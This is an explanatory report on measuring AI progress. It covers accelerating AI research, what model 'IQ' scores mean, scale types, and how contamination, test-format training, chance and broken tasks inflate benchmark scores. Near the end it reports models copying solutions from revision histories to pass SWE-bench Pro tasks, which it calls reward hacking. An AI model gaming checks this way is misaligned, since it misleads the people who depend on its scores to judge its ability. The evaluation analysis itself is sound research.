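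Reinforcement learning is a good candidate for the first, since Epoch AI found the acceleration in fields where a program can check the answers. Popst expects its effect to be temporary, because companies are scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on a method can increase that spending a hundredfold before it uses the whole budget. Once the method takes half the budget, the company can only double it. After that, spending on the method can grow only as fast as the budget, and progress should slow unless the method becomes more efficient.

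The gain from using more computing power for each answer is also probably largely one-off. A developer can switch from immediate answers to long reasoning only once, and further gains of this kind require more computing power for every answer. This fits reasoning models' higher starting level in Epoch AI's study, but it doesn't so easily explain why they then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

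METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the second acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI now complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

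Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each had contributed half and compute kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the speedup in algorithms.

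Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, about 12 times, but the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If researchers' work counted for a third of the result instead of half, the range of four to nine times would become eight to 27.

If AI assistance is the main cause, the acceleration could reinforce itself, since better models would speed up the research that produces the next ones. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. However, each improvement takes more work to find than the last. If the speed-up from AI assistance stayed at tenfold, progress would gradually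 slow, so even maintaining the present pace requires a speed-up that keeps growing.

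## What does it mean to say that a model gained IQ points?

AI researchers measure progress in index points and task lengths, units they devised for their own use. Many public claims use IQ points instead, because most people have some idea of what an IQ of 130 means. In February 2025 Sam Altman said that models were gaining about one standard deviation of IQ (15 points) a year, and added that this was not a scientific estimate. Others have published figures that look more exact.

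### Where the figures come from

Many of the IQ scores reported for models come from TrackingAI, a website run by the American journalist Maxim Lott. It gives models an online test made by the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 visual puzzles. Each shows a grid of nine boxes with one empty, and the test taker picks one of six shapes to complete the pattern. People have 25 minutes, every right answer earns one point, and the result is an IQ between 85 and 145. Mensa Norway warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one.

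Because the puzzles are public, Lott also wrote a second set and kept it offline, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* (2024). In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the Mensa puzzles but only 116 on the unpublished ones, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 136 on the unpublished test in July 2026 and was one of the first models to pass 130 on it, according to the Taiwanese news site ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). By September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had solved all 35 Mensa puzzles in seven runs in a row. TrackingAI converts a perfect result to an IQ of 151, according to *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026) on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易).

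AI IQ, a website by the engineer Ryan Shea, estimates models' IQs from benchmark scores instead of an IQ test. According to VentureBeat, the site sorts 12 benchmarks into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning, converts each score into an IQ using a curve that Shea calibrated by hand, and averages the results for the four areas. On this scale, the best models rose from about 75 in October 2023 to about 135 in early 2026.

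*What AI scores while we can still keep score* (2026) takes a third approach and estimates a model's IQ from how rare a person who matched its performance would be. About 7,000 American students a year qualify for the AIME, a mathematics contest, out of roughly 4.1 million people born in the same year. That is one in 600, which corresponds to an IQ of 144. A perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad corresponds to 177. But contest results depend on interest and training as well as ability, and sometimes on the rules. The American Olympiad team has six places a year, which gives a team member an IQ equivalent of 170. If the team had twelve places, the same students would get 168 with no change in their ability.

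These sources imply very different rates of progress:

| Measure | Earlier score | Later score | IQ points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's impression | – | – | 15 |
| Unpublished test, o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 116 (April 2025) | 136 (July 2026) | 16 |
| Rarity in mathematics contests | 144 (2024) | 177 (2026) | about 17 |
| Mensa puzzles, best model | just over 100 (March 2024) | 151 (September 2026) | 20 |
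| AI IQ, best model | 75 (October 2023) | 135 (early 2026) | 24 |

The periods overlap and many of the models are the same, so most of the variation comes from the method. Altman's guess is at the low end. Similar figures in different rows don't necessarily confirm one another, because a point on one scale isn't necessarily equal to a point on another.

### How test makers produce a human IQ

A person's IQ states a rank in a population. Test makers first give their questions to a norming sample, a group of people who represent that population. For the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), the sample was 2,450 Americans, according to Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, a 2023 article by the psychologist Eka Roivainen. For each raw score, the test makers find the proportion p of the sample that did worse. They then look up the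 point on a normal curve that has the same proportion below it:

IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

In a normal distribution, a fraction p of values fall below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the mean, with negative values indicating points below the mean. IQ scales set the mean to 100 and the standard deviation to 15 by convention.

Suppose someone answers 27 questions correctly and does better than 2,230 of the 2,450 people in the sample. Then p is 0.91. On a normal curve, 91% of values lie below a point 1.34 standard deviations above the mean, so this person's IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.34, or about 120.

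Now suppose that 98 people in the sample scored exactly 27. Someone with 28 correct answers also did better than those 98, which puts them ahead of 95% of the sample and gives them an IQ of 125. If only 20 people had scored 27, the same extra answer would have added less than one IQ point. The number of points an extra answer adds depends on how many people the test-taker passes, not on how much more ability the answer requires.

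The distances between IQs therefore depend on the shape of the curve. Going from 100 to 115 means overtaking 34% of the population, and going from 130 to 145 means overtaking about 2%. Both are 15 points because the test makers chose a normal curve. Another curve would have changed the distances without changing anyone's rank.

Because IQ is based on rank among people, the scale also has an upper limit. If a model started at 100 and gained 15 points a year, its score after two years would be one that only one person in 44 reaches, and after six years one that only one in a billion reaches. During the seventh year it would pass about 195, the IQ corresponding to the highest rank among the eight billion people alive. Beyond that, Altman's rate would have no meaning in terms of human ranks, however fast the models were improving.

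### Why the scale does not carry over to models

OpenAI's models of 2023 and early 2024 received very different IQs. Roivainen gave ChatGPT five verbal parts of the WAIS in March 2023 and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. Lott's write-up *AIs ranked by IQ* gave ChatGPT-4 an IQ of 85 a year later, and AI IQ puts GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, at about 75. The models differed, but by less than the roughly five standard deviations between 75 and 155. About 95% of people have an IQ above 75, but few of them could match GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU.

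#### No norming sample

Giving a model an IQ means comparing it with people, which requires good data on people. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* argues that such data are the only way to calibrate what a score means, and that ideally they would show the distribution of results across the whole population. AI IQ instead uses curves that Shea drew by hand. VentureBeat notes that the site shows the shape of each curve but does not publish the raw data or the exact conversions.

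Shea's choices could also exaggerate the growth. The site deliberately lowers a model's score when benchmark results are missing, and most of the 12 benchmarks came out after GPT-4 Turbo. Part of the 60-point rise since then may come from better coverage of newer models. Shea will also need to recalibrate the curves as the tests saturate. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC Prize competition rose from 24% to 91% in a year on ARC-AGI-2, one of the site's two tests of abstract reasoning.

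Norming the test on models instead, so that 100 stood for the average model, would require a population to sample, and models have no natural one. Lewis points out that any measure based on rank would depend on how companies schedule their releases. If a company split one large upgrade into 100 small ones, it would put 100 new models at the top of the ranking, and progress would look explosive even though the final model was the same.

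#### Three points for every puzzle

TrackingAI's published results make it possible to work out how its Mensa scores arise. Six correct answers gave an IQ of 64, 13 gave 85, 34 give 148 and 35 give 151. All four results fit one simple rule:

IQ = 46 + 3 × number of correct answers

A gain of 15 IQ points on this test therefore means five more correct answers out of 35. The scale stops being informative at both ends. Guessing at random among six options gives about six correct answers, so a test taker with no ability would score an IQ of about 64. At the upper end, 33 correct answers give 145, the highest IQ that Mensa Norway reports for people, and TrackingAI extends the same rule to scores of 34 and 35.

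Norming data could hardly support that continuation. Only about one person in 3,000 has an IQ of 151 or more, so even a sample as large as the WAIS's would contain fewer than one such person on average. The last few points for models rest on equally little evidence. 网易 reports that almost every model solved the first ten puzzles, but only five solved number 35 and only two solved number 33, so one or two puzzles decide the ranking of the strongest models.

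Chance also affects the scores. In 2025, CryptoSlate criticised TrackingAI for publishing no confidence intervals, although each score is an average of seven runs. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in a single run, but not the effect of which puzzles are on the test. By the standard formula for sampling error, a model that solves 30 of 35 puzzles has a standard error of about two puzzles, or six IQ points. Published scores for the same model also differ. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports a score of 150 on the Mensa puzzles, while VentureBeat cites a TrackingAI ranking that puts the model at 145.

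These limits invalidate the best-known projection of model IQs. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš and Gams, 2025) fitted straight lines to TrackingAI's results from May 2024 to September 2025, and projected IQs of about 170 on the Mensa puzzles and 145 on the unpublished test for September 2026. But a score of 170 would require 41 correct answers, and the Mensa test has only 35 questions. The Mensa line also rises too steeply, because the data behind it start at about 80 in May 2024, although Claude 3 had already scored just over 100 that March.

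The projection for the unpublished test was closer. The projected score reached 140 in June 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 136 in July. Jaš and Gams warn that talk of AI surpassing human IQ may be misleading, because it assumes that AI and human scores are comparable.

#### Practice and presentation

An IQ norm describes people who see the questions for the first time. *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results* (2023), a reply to Roivainen by another trained psychologist, objects that models break this assumption, since their training data may have included the same questions. Such exposure would explain the gap between models' scores on TrackingAI's two tests. In April 2025 the gap was 20 points for o3, 31 for GPT-4o (95 against 64) and nine for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (106 against 97). By mid-2026 it was about nine for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the Mensa test cannot measure much above that model's score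 of 145.

The gap between scores on the Mensa puzzles and the unpublished test may come from contamination, but the unpublished questions may also be harder for everyone. CryptoSlate found that TrackingAI did not explain how it converted scores to the IQ scale. The rise on the unpublished test is still better evidence of improvement than the rise on the Mensa puzzles. A model can't have memorised questions that were never online, though it may have been trained on thousands of similar ones.

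Early models could barely interpret the puzzle images. Lott noticed in 2024 that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread, so he described all 35 puzzles in words. He tried to make each description exact enough for a clever blind person to draw the puzzle. ChatGPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, which gave it its score of 85.

Changing the test format can affect a model's score more than a generation of improvement does. In April 2025, o1 Pro scored 122 on the Mensa puzzles when they were described in words and 86 when they were shown as images. It is unclear which score is the right one. The images test visual perception as well as reasoning, but a description gives away part of the solution, because whoever writes "a circle with a dot at the top" has already decided which features matter. This problem has largely disappeared for the newest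 models. The versions of GPT-5.6 that read the images scored 136, the same as those that read text, and Astra got its perfect score on the image version.

#### No evidence of measurement invariance

Even if the test were properly normed, kept secret and presented to everyone in the same way, comparing models with people would still require measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. A person and a model with the same ability would need to have the same chance of solving each puzzle. Test makers check for this between groups of people, such as native speakers and immigrants, because a vocabulary question can measure reasoning in one group and knowledge of the language in the other.

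There is little evidence of invariance for models. Mensa Norway's puzzles get harder for people as the test goes on, and they broadly do for models too, as invariance would predict. But puzzle 33 is harder for models than puzzle 35, and the order of difficulty could be similar even if models and people solve the puzzles in quite different ways.

In 2003 the computer scientists Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a simple program that did quite well on standard IQ tests but could do nothing else. The same answers would have been good evidence of general intelligence in a person, but here they were evidence only that the program's designers had studied IQ tests.

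### Why an IQ predicts job performance in people

Employers care about IQ because it helps predict how well people do work that isn't on the test. Lewis describes it as a reasonably good predictor of academic achievement and job performance. Jobs don't involve solving the grids of shapes found in IQ tests, so IQ must be related to other abilities that work requires.

In people, those abilities go together. Clearer Thinking's *Beyond simple intelligence tests* describes a study of a wide range of mental tasks in which scores on nearly every pair of tasks were positively correlated. A single weighted average of the scores can therefore account for a substantial share of the differences between people. People who are good at the puzzles also tend to learn new procedures quickly and spot mistakes in instructions, both of which help in most jobs.

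People also share many abilities that an IQ test doesn't measure. Two job applicants with IQs of 100 and 120 can both remember what happened yesterday, read a clock and notice when a colleague is confused, so the test only has to measure how they differ. A model with a high IQ score may lack some of these shared abilities. A critic quoted by VentureBeat observed that GPT-5.5, with an estimated IQ of 136, failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces.

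Roivainen's article contains the faulty inference in its simplest form. ChatGPT could not take the non-verbal parts of the WAIS, but Roivainen concluded that it appeared "very intelligent by any human standards" because verbal and overall IQ correlate strongly in the norming sample. That sample was 2,450 Americans, so the correlation doesn't show that ChatGPT's verbal score predicts its overall ability. Roivainen then undermined the conclusion by asking ChatGPT for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. Instead of answering "Sebastian", ChatGPT said it needed to know which Sebastian was meant.

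Even in people, training can raise a test score without raising general intelligence. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and those who manage more tend to have slightly higher IQs. Lewis notes that memory athletes train themselves to repeat hundreds of digits without becoming exceptional at anything else. Similarly, a model that has practised visual puzzles intensively may score well on them without being as good at other tasks.

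Epoch AI found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill can often predict similar skills in people but does not in AI, which is too strong as a general claim. Because models' scores are correlated across benchmarks, Lewis expects that IQ tests would give some information about models, but much less than they give about people.

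The correlation among models suggests that a model with a higher puzzle score will probably be better at other things than a model with a lower one. It doesn't show that a model with an IQ of 130 can do what people with an IQ of 130 do, because models and people differ in what the test leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that neither excellent results on an IQ test nor failure at an obvious task is enough to establish whether a system has broad ability.

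### The case for using IQ anyway

People who like these charts mostly make a practical argument. The technology commentator Thibaut Mélen said that AI IQ made progress much easier to understand than "another giant leaderboard table", and the business strategist Brian Vellmure said that the results matched personal experience. VentureBeat agrees that the method is partly opaque and the metaphor can mislead, but thinks it would be worse for buyers to have to compare dozens of tables with different rules.

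The IQ figures are defensible as a ranking. It doesn't take a norming sample to show that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-4o on the same unpublished questions. The ranking is less trustworthy for models with similar scores. In May 2026, AI IQ listed GPT-5.5 at 136, Opus 4.7 at 132, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 131, and Opus 4.6 at 129, and slightly different hand-drawn curves could easily reorder the last four.

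But a plain ranking, or any index with an arbitrary scale, would show the order of the models just as well. The IQ label adds only a comparison with people, which is unsupported. Readers may also mistake scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for IQs because they fall in a similar range, but Epoch AI set GPT-5's score at 150 only to fix the scale.

### Is any score an interval scale?

Other measures have the same problem with distances as IQ. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. In degrees Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Statements such as "progress has doubled its pace" or "this was the largest step so far" make sense only on an interval scale, because they compare the sizes of differences.

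Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability can show how much better one model is than another. Any such measure depends on a link between the score and the ability the test measures, and another between that ability and what people care about. Scores can still give the right ranking when these links are loose. A pupil who gets six answers out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four. But to conclude that the first pupil is 50% better, both links would have to be almost as strict as a law of nature.

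Three of the measures described so far show how much the choice of scale matters. Each row compares the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first two rows use the rounded horizons that Obsolete lists, so their doublings differ slightly from those implied by Epoch AI's ratios.

| Scale | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Second step compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
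| Time horizon in minutes | 4.9 | 132 | 27 times as large |
| Time horizon in doublings | 5.1 | 4.8 | slightly smaller |
| Ability in the Rosetta Stone paper | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.6 times as large |

All three scales put the models in the same order. But the second step looks like a disappointment or a breakthrough depending on the scale, even though the first two rows use the same measurements.

#### Raw scores and the ECI

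The value of an extra percentage point depends on what the system is used for, even though percentages look like a natural scale. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it gets practically everything right, with a system that proposes scientific breakthroughs, which would transform the world if one idea in a hundred worked. Nearly all of the autopilot's value comes from the last fraction of a percentage point, while most of the scientific system's value comes from the first few points.

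Distances on the ECI come from the S-shaped curve that links ability to scores. Epoch AI chose this curve by convention, much as the makers of IQ tests chose the normal curve. Lewis considers the exact shape a fairly minor problem. Replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives very similar results, with a correlation of about 0.97, so the broad trend doesn't depend on fine details of the curve.

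The assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve is a larger problem. If models improved ever more slowly while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores could still climb at a steady pace. The statistical model can separate these two effects only by assuming a shared curve, which real benchmarks follow only roughly.

Statisticians can drop that assumption, but then they recover only the order of the models. They can instead make the stricter assumption that all questions separate strong and weak test takers equally sharply. Under this assumption, known as the Rasch model, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question, so equal intervals mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. But the scale still measures only the ability to answer test questions. Chess ratings are limited in the same way,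 because they measure the odds of winning. A computer that won every game against humans would have an infinitely higher rating without being infinitely better at chess.

Makers of school tests have struggled with this for decades. To follow pupils over several years, they have to link the exams for different ages into one scale. Depending on the linking method, the same children appear to learn faster or slower as they grow up, and there is little evidence to show which method is right. School exams also have far better data, with hundreds of questions answered by thousands of pupils, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with many of the scores missing.

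#### Time horizons

A time horizon is measured in minutes, which have a true zero and equal intervals. Lewis objects that minutes of human work may not be proportional to capability.

In METR's results, each additional 6 percentage points of tasks passed goes with about one doubling of the horizon. The suite has 228 tasks, so 6 points is roughly 14 tasks. A model that passes 14 more tasks than its predecessor has about twice the horizon, and one that passes 28 more has about four times the horizon. Steady growth in the number of tasks passed therefore appears as exponential growth when the horizon is measured in minutes.

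Part of this follows from METR's formula, which uses the logarithm of the horizon as a model's ability. All the models attempt the same tasks, so the number passed nearly determines that ability. But the pattern isn't true by definition, because METR separately measured or estimated how long the tasks take humans, and success could have fallen with task length in some other way.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in models' horizons comes from the human times used to measure them. The time a person needs seems to multiply with each step in difficulty. Someone who knows the multiplication tables can answer in a second a question that takes a child a minute, but might need weeks of study to solve an exam problem for doctoral students. The time also appears to shrink by a multiple with each step in ability. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its outside testers on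 tasks taken from METR's code, though few would say they were ten times as capable. A task's length therefore depends on who does it. If human times grow exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves at a constant rate will have an exponentially growing horizon.

The update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised the time horizon from 293 to 719 minutes. If minutes were a literal measure of capability, this gain would be larger than all earlier progress combined. By the rule of 6 points per doubling, it required solving about 18 more of the 228 tasks. The gain is less extreme on the 80% horizon, where it equals about 40% of all earlier progress.

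Anything that keeps doubling gains more in its latest doubling than in its whole earlier history, so the oddity is not in itself a refutation. A savings account that keeps doubling does the same, and this doesn't seem paradoxical because the saver wants money. Whether the comparison between the two versions of Opus is absurd depends on whether minutes of human work are what we want from a model.

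#### Two replies

Employers pay for labour by the hour, so they want minutes of work. Lewis accepts that a model able to do tasks twice as long could reasonably count as twice as productive. On this view, exponential growth in the horizon is real growth in something valuable, whatever it implies about intelligence. But measured usefulness has followed the horizon only loosely. While horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies found effects on software engineers' productivity ranging from a loss of about 20% to a gain of about 20%, with many caveats.

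Economic measures avoid the conversion. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade directly measures its value to them, and a doubling of unemployment would matter even if no one could say how capable the models behind it were. Lewis regards economic measures as the least bad option for this reason. However, they lag behind capability gains and also reflect subsidies, competition and how quickly companies reorganise their work.

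The other reply is that many comparisons remain valid without an interval scale. If one model is better than another, it remains better however we stretch or compress the scale. Some comparisons of distance also hold. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 must be larger than the step from o3-pro to GPT-5, because o3-pro lies between GPT-4 and GPT-5. We can also roughly compare gaps that are very unequal. Lewis's example is that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do, although there is no unit of democracy.

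The date on which a model first passes a given test, or first completes a given month-long project, is also the same on every scale. Forecasting that date requires a measure on which past progress has been regular and a reason to expect the regularity to last, but equal steps on the measure don't have to be equal gains in capability. The logarithm of METR's horizon has risen fairly steadily for years, which makes it useful for predicting future horizons even if each doubling represents a different gain in capability. Claiming that AI itself is improving exponentially also requires a reason to measure capability by the horizon rather than its logarithm, because the same growth is a straight line on the logarithmic scale.

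## How much of a score gain is real improvement?

Several things can raise a benchmark score without a matching rise in ability. In the best-measured cases, they usually added no more than about 20 points, which is enough to reverse the order of closely ranked models but not to explain the largest gains between generations. Outsiders can't say exactly how much of one model's gain is real, because they don't know what was in its training data. Other errors make scores understate ability, so correcting a score can also raise it.

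### Test questions in the training data

The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions as hard as the old ones and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The two sets were about equally hard for people, who solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes.

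Models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the frontier models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved over half of the new problems, so it could do the mathematics even though contamination had inflated its score.

Scores were more inflated on a harder contest, the AIME. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions, using human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 edition than their 2025 results would predict, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for the HMMT, a less prominent contest. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so some of the gap could arise because the 2024 problems happened to suit models better than people.

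Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions to describe people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell by seven points, though GPT-4o's did not fall. However, indirect descriptions can make a question harder for anyone. DeepSeek-R1 also scored only 29% on the original wording, close to chance, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

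Researchers can also check whether a model has seen a test question by hiding part of it, such as one of the wrong answers, and asking the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded far more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated ones. This suggests that the models had seen the older questions, but it doesn't show how much their scores rose as a result. A negative result also doesn't prove that a test is free of contamination. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a review of 55 studies concluded that no detection method works reliably for every type of contamination and every stage of training.

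#### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents contamination in one of the most cited programming benchmarks. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from public software projects, so the original fixes are online. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task and check what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the task's ID and wrote out details of the problem and the fix, including the correct line numbers.

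Such knowledge is especially useful when a task is faulty. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the task description. A model that solves the problem will probably still fail those tests unless it has memorized the name from the original repair.

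The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the test. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, but GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 96.2%. That limit may be somewhat higher, because a model can sometimes guess a missing detail. Still, gains above 84% are weak evidence of better programming. OpenAI regards the earlier gains on the test as a strong signal of progress.

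### Disguised copies of test questions

Developers usually remove training texts that share long strings of words with a test. This misses texts that pose the same problem in different words, which Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched Olmo 3's public training data and found semantic duplicates for every task in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the tasks in a set from the contest site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

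To measure the effect, the researchers trained two versions of each of three small models. They trained the clean version on 10,000 ordinary examples. For the other, they replaced 500 of those examples with four reworded copies of each of 125 questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. Four copies per question was the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo's data. The versions trained on the copies scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean versions on 125 other MuSR questions that had no copies in the training data. For Olmo, part of the difference arose because the clean version got worse during training.

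In another experiment, training on copies raised Olmo's MuSR score by about 20 points but didn't improve its score on a related test. This is only weak evidence that Olmo learned a narrow skill, because it scored near chance on the related test throughout. By contrast, training on reworded programming exercises from MBPP also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%.

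These results limit what we can conclude from private questions. If training on copies of some questions makes a model better at all questions of the same style, the model will also do better on private questions in that style. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, has both public and private questions. Across 47 model configurations, the two sets gave almost the same ability estimates, with a correlation of 0.97. Removing public tasks from METR's suite also had little effect for most models. Both findings are good evidence that the models had not memorized the public answers, but they can't rule out a skill limited to questions of this kind.

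Spiesberger and colleagues argue that benchmark gains are partly general improvement and partly a narrower kind, and that standard filters don't separate the two. Their training experiments used models with seven to nine billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

### Training for the type of test

A developer can also train a model on the kind of task that a test contains without using any of the test's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured the effect in 56 models. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored seven points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on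 both tests, too little to distinguish from chance.

The question format explained much of the difference. On two other tests, newer models had a large lead when the questions were multiple choice with all the options listed, as in MMLU, but no clear lead when the evaluator checked only which answer text a model assigned the highest probability. The newer models had apparently become better at taking this type of multiple-choice test.

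The finding undermines the claim that developers had learned to get much more ability out of the same compute in this period, at least as these two tests measured it. It doesn't show that bigger models are no better than smaller ones, because the comparison holds training compute constant, and scores still rose with compute after the extra training.

Targeted training can still raise a benchmark score as much as a new generation of models does. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of materials research, extra training in the field raised the score of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters from 36.7% to 55.4%, just above GPT-6 Astra's 53.7%. The Qwen model may really have become good at materials research, but the result isn't evidence that it matches Astra at anything else.

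### How large a gap has to be

Even on a clean test, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be in it. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a model that answers a share p of N questions correctly, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

With 100 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or four points. The 95% confidence interval extends about eight points on either side of the score. If two models' errors are independent, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

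Many published gaps are smaller than that. The table shows which gaps on *FrontierMath* and in the contests that Balunovic and colleagues studied are too large to be due to chance. Project Euler is a website of math problems that require programming.

| Test | Models | Scores | Gap in points | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four contests, 130 problems | GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 91.3% and 90.4% | 0.9 | No |
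| FrontierMat | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol | 53.7% and 51.4% | 2.3 | No |
| FrontierMat | GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.7% and 47.6% | 6.1 | Yes |
| Project Euler, 20 problems | GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 55.0% and 47.5% | 7.5 | No |
| HMMT 2025, 30 problems | GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 88.3% and under 10% | over 78 | Yes |

The 7.5-point gap on Project Euler is inconclusive because, with 20 problems, each score has a margin of error of 11 points. *FrontierMat* has a margin of about five points. It also compares the models question by question, which cancels some of the chance variation because both models answer the same easy and hard questions.

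Published margins of error can be too narrow. Balunovic and colleagues give GPT-5's average of 91.3% a margin of 2.4 points, treating four answers to each of 130 problems as 520 independent trials. But repeated attempts at one problem provide little information about how the model would do on others. Using 130 as the number of trials gives a margin of 4.9 points, which is a better guide to performance in a new contest.

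Chance therefore affects rankings much more than comparisons between distant generations. Stanford HAI reports that on some tests of tax, mortgage, finance and legal work, as little as three points separates the top 15 models. At scores around 80%, even a 1,000-question test could not reliably distinguish first place from fifteenth, because a gap smaller than about 3.5 points could be due to chance.

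### Publishing the best of several results

Developers can get a higher score by chance if they test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. If ten equally good versions are tested, each score has a standard error of four points, and the errors are independent, the highest score will be about six points too high on average.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, examined this problem on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between their answers. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the ranking becomes less reliable if developers can privately test or swap versions of a model. Some companies also get more of the platform's data than others, and training on such data improves results on similar tests. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specialised versions of its Llama 4 model to climb leaderboards, which Meta disputed.

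A modest benefit from selection could change which model ranks first on Arena, because the leaders are so close. In March 2026, the best models from the top four companies were within 22 points of one another. On Arena's chess-style rating scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes.

### Faulty tests and shortcuts

After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, while others accepted incomplete ones. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

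The engineers who reviewed the tasks for OpenAI considered 34% of them broken. In about 9% of all tasks, the main fault was a check that was too lax. A good solution might fail the other broken tasks, about 25% of the test, so the highest score a model could fairly earn is roughly 75%. The best score is above this, so models have probably passed some tasks for the wrong reasons.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories instead of solving the tasks. Such copying is a form of reward hacking, and more capable agents may be better at it, so their scores can rise without a matching gain in the skill the test is meant to measure.

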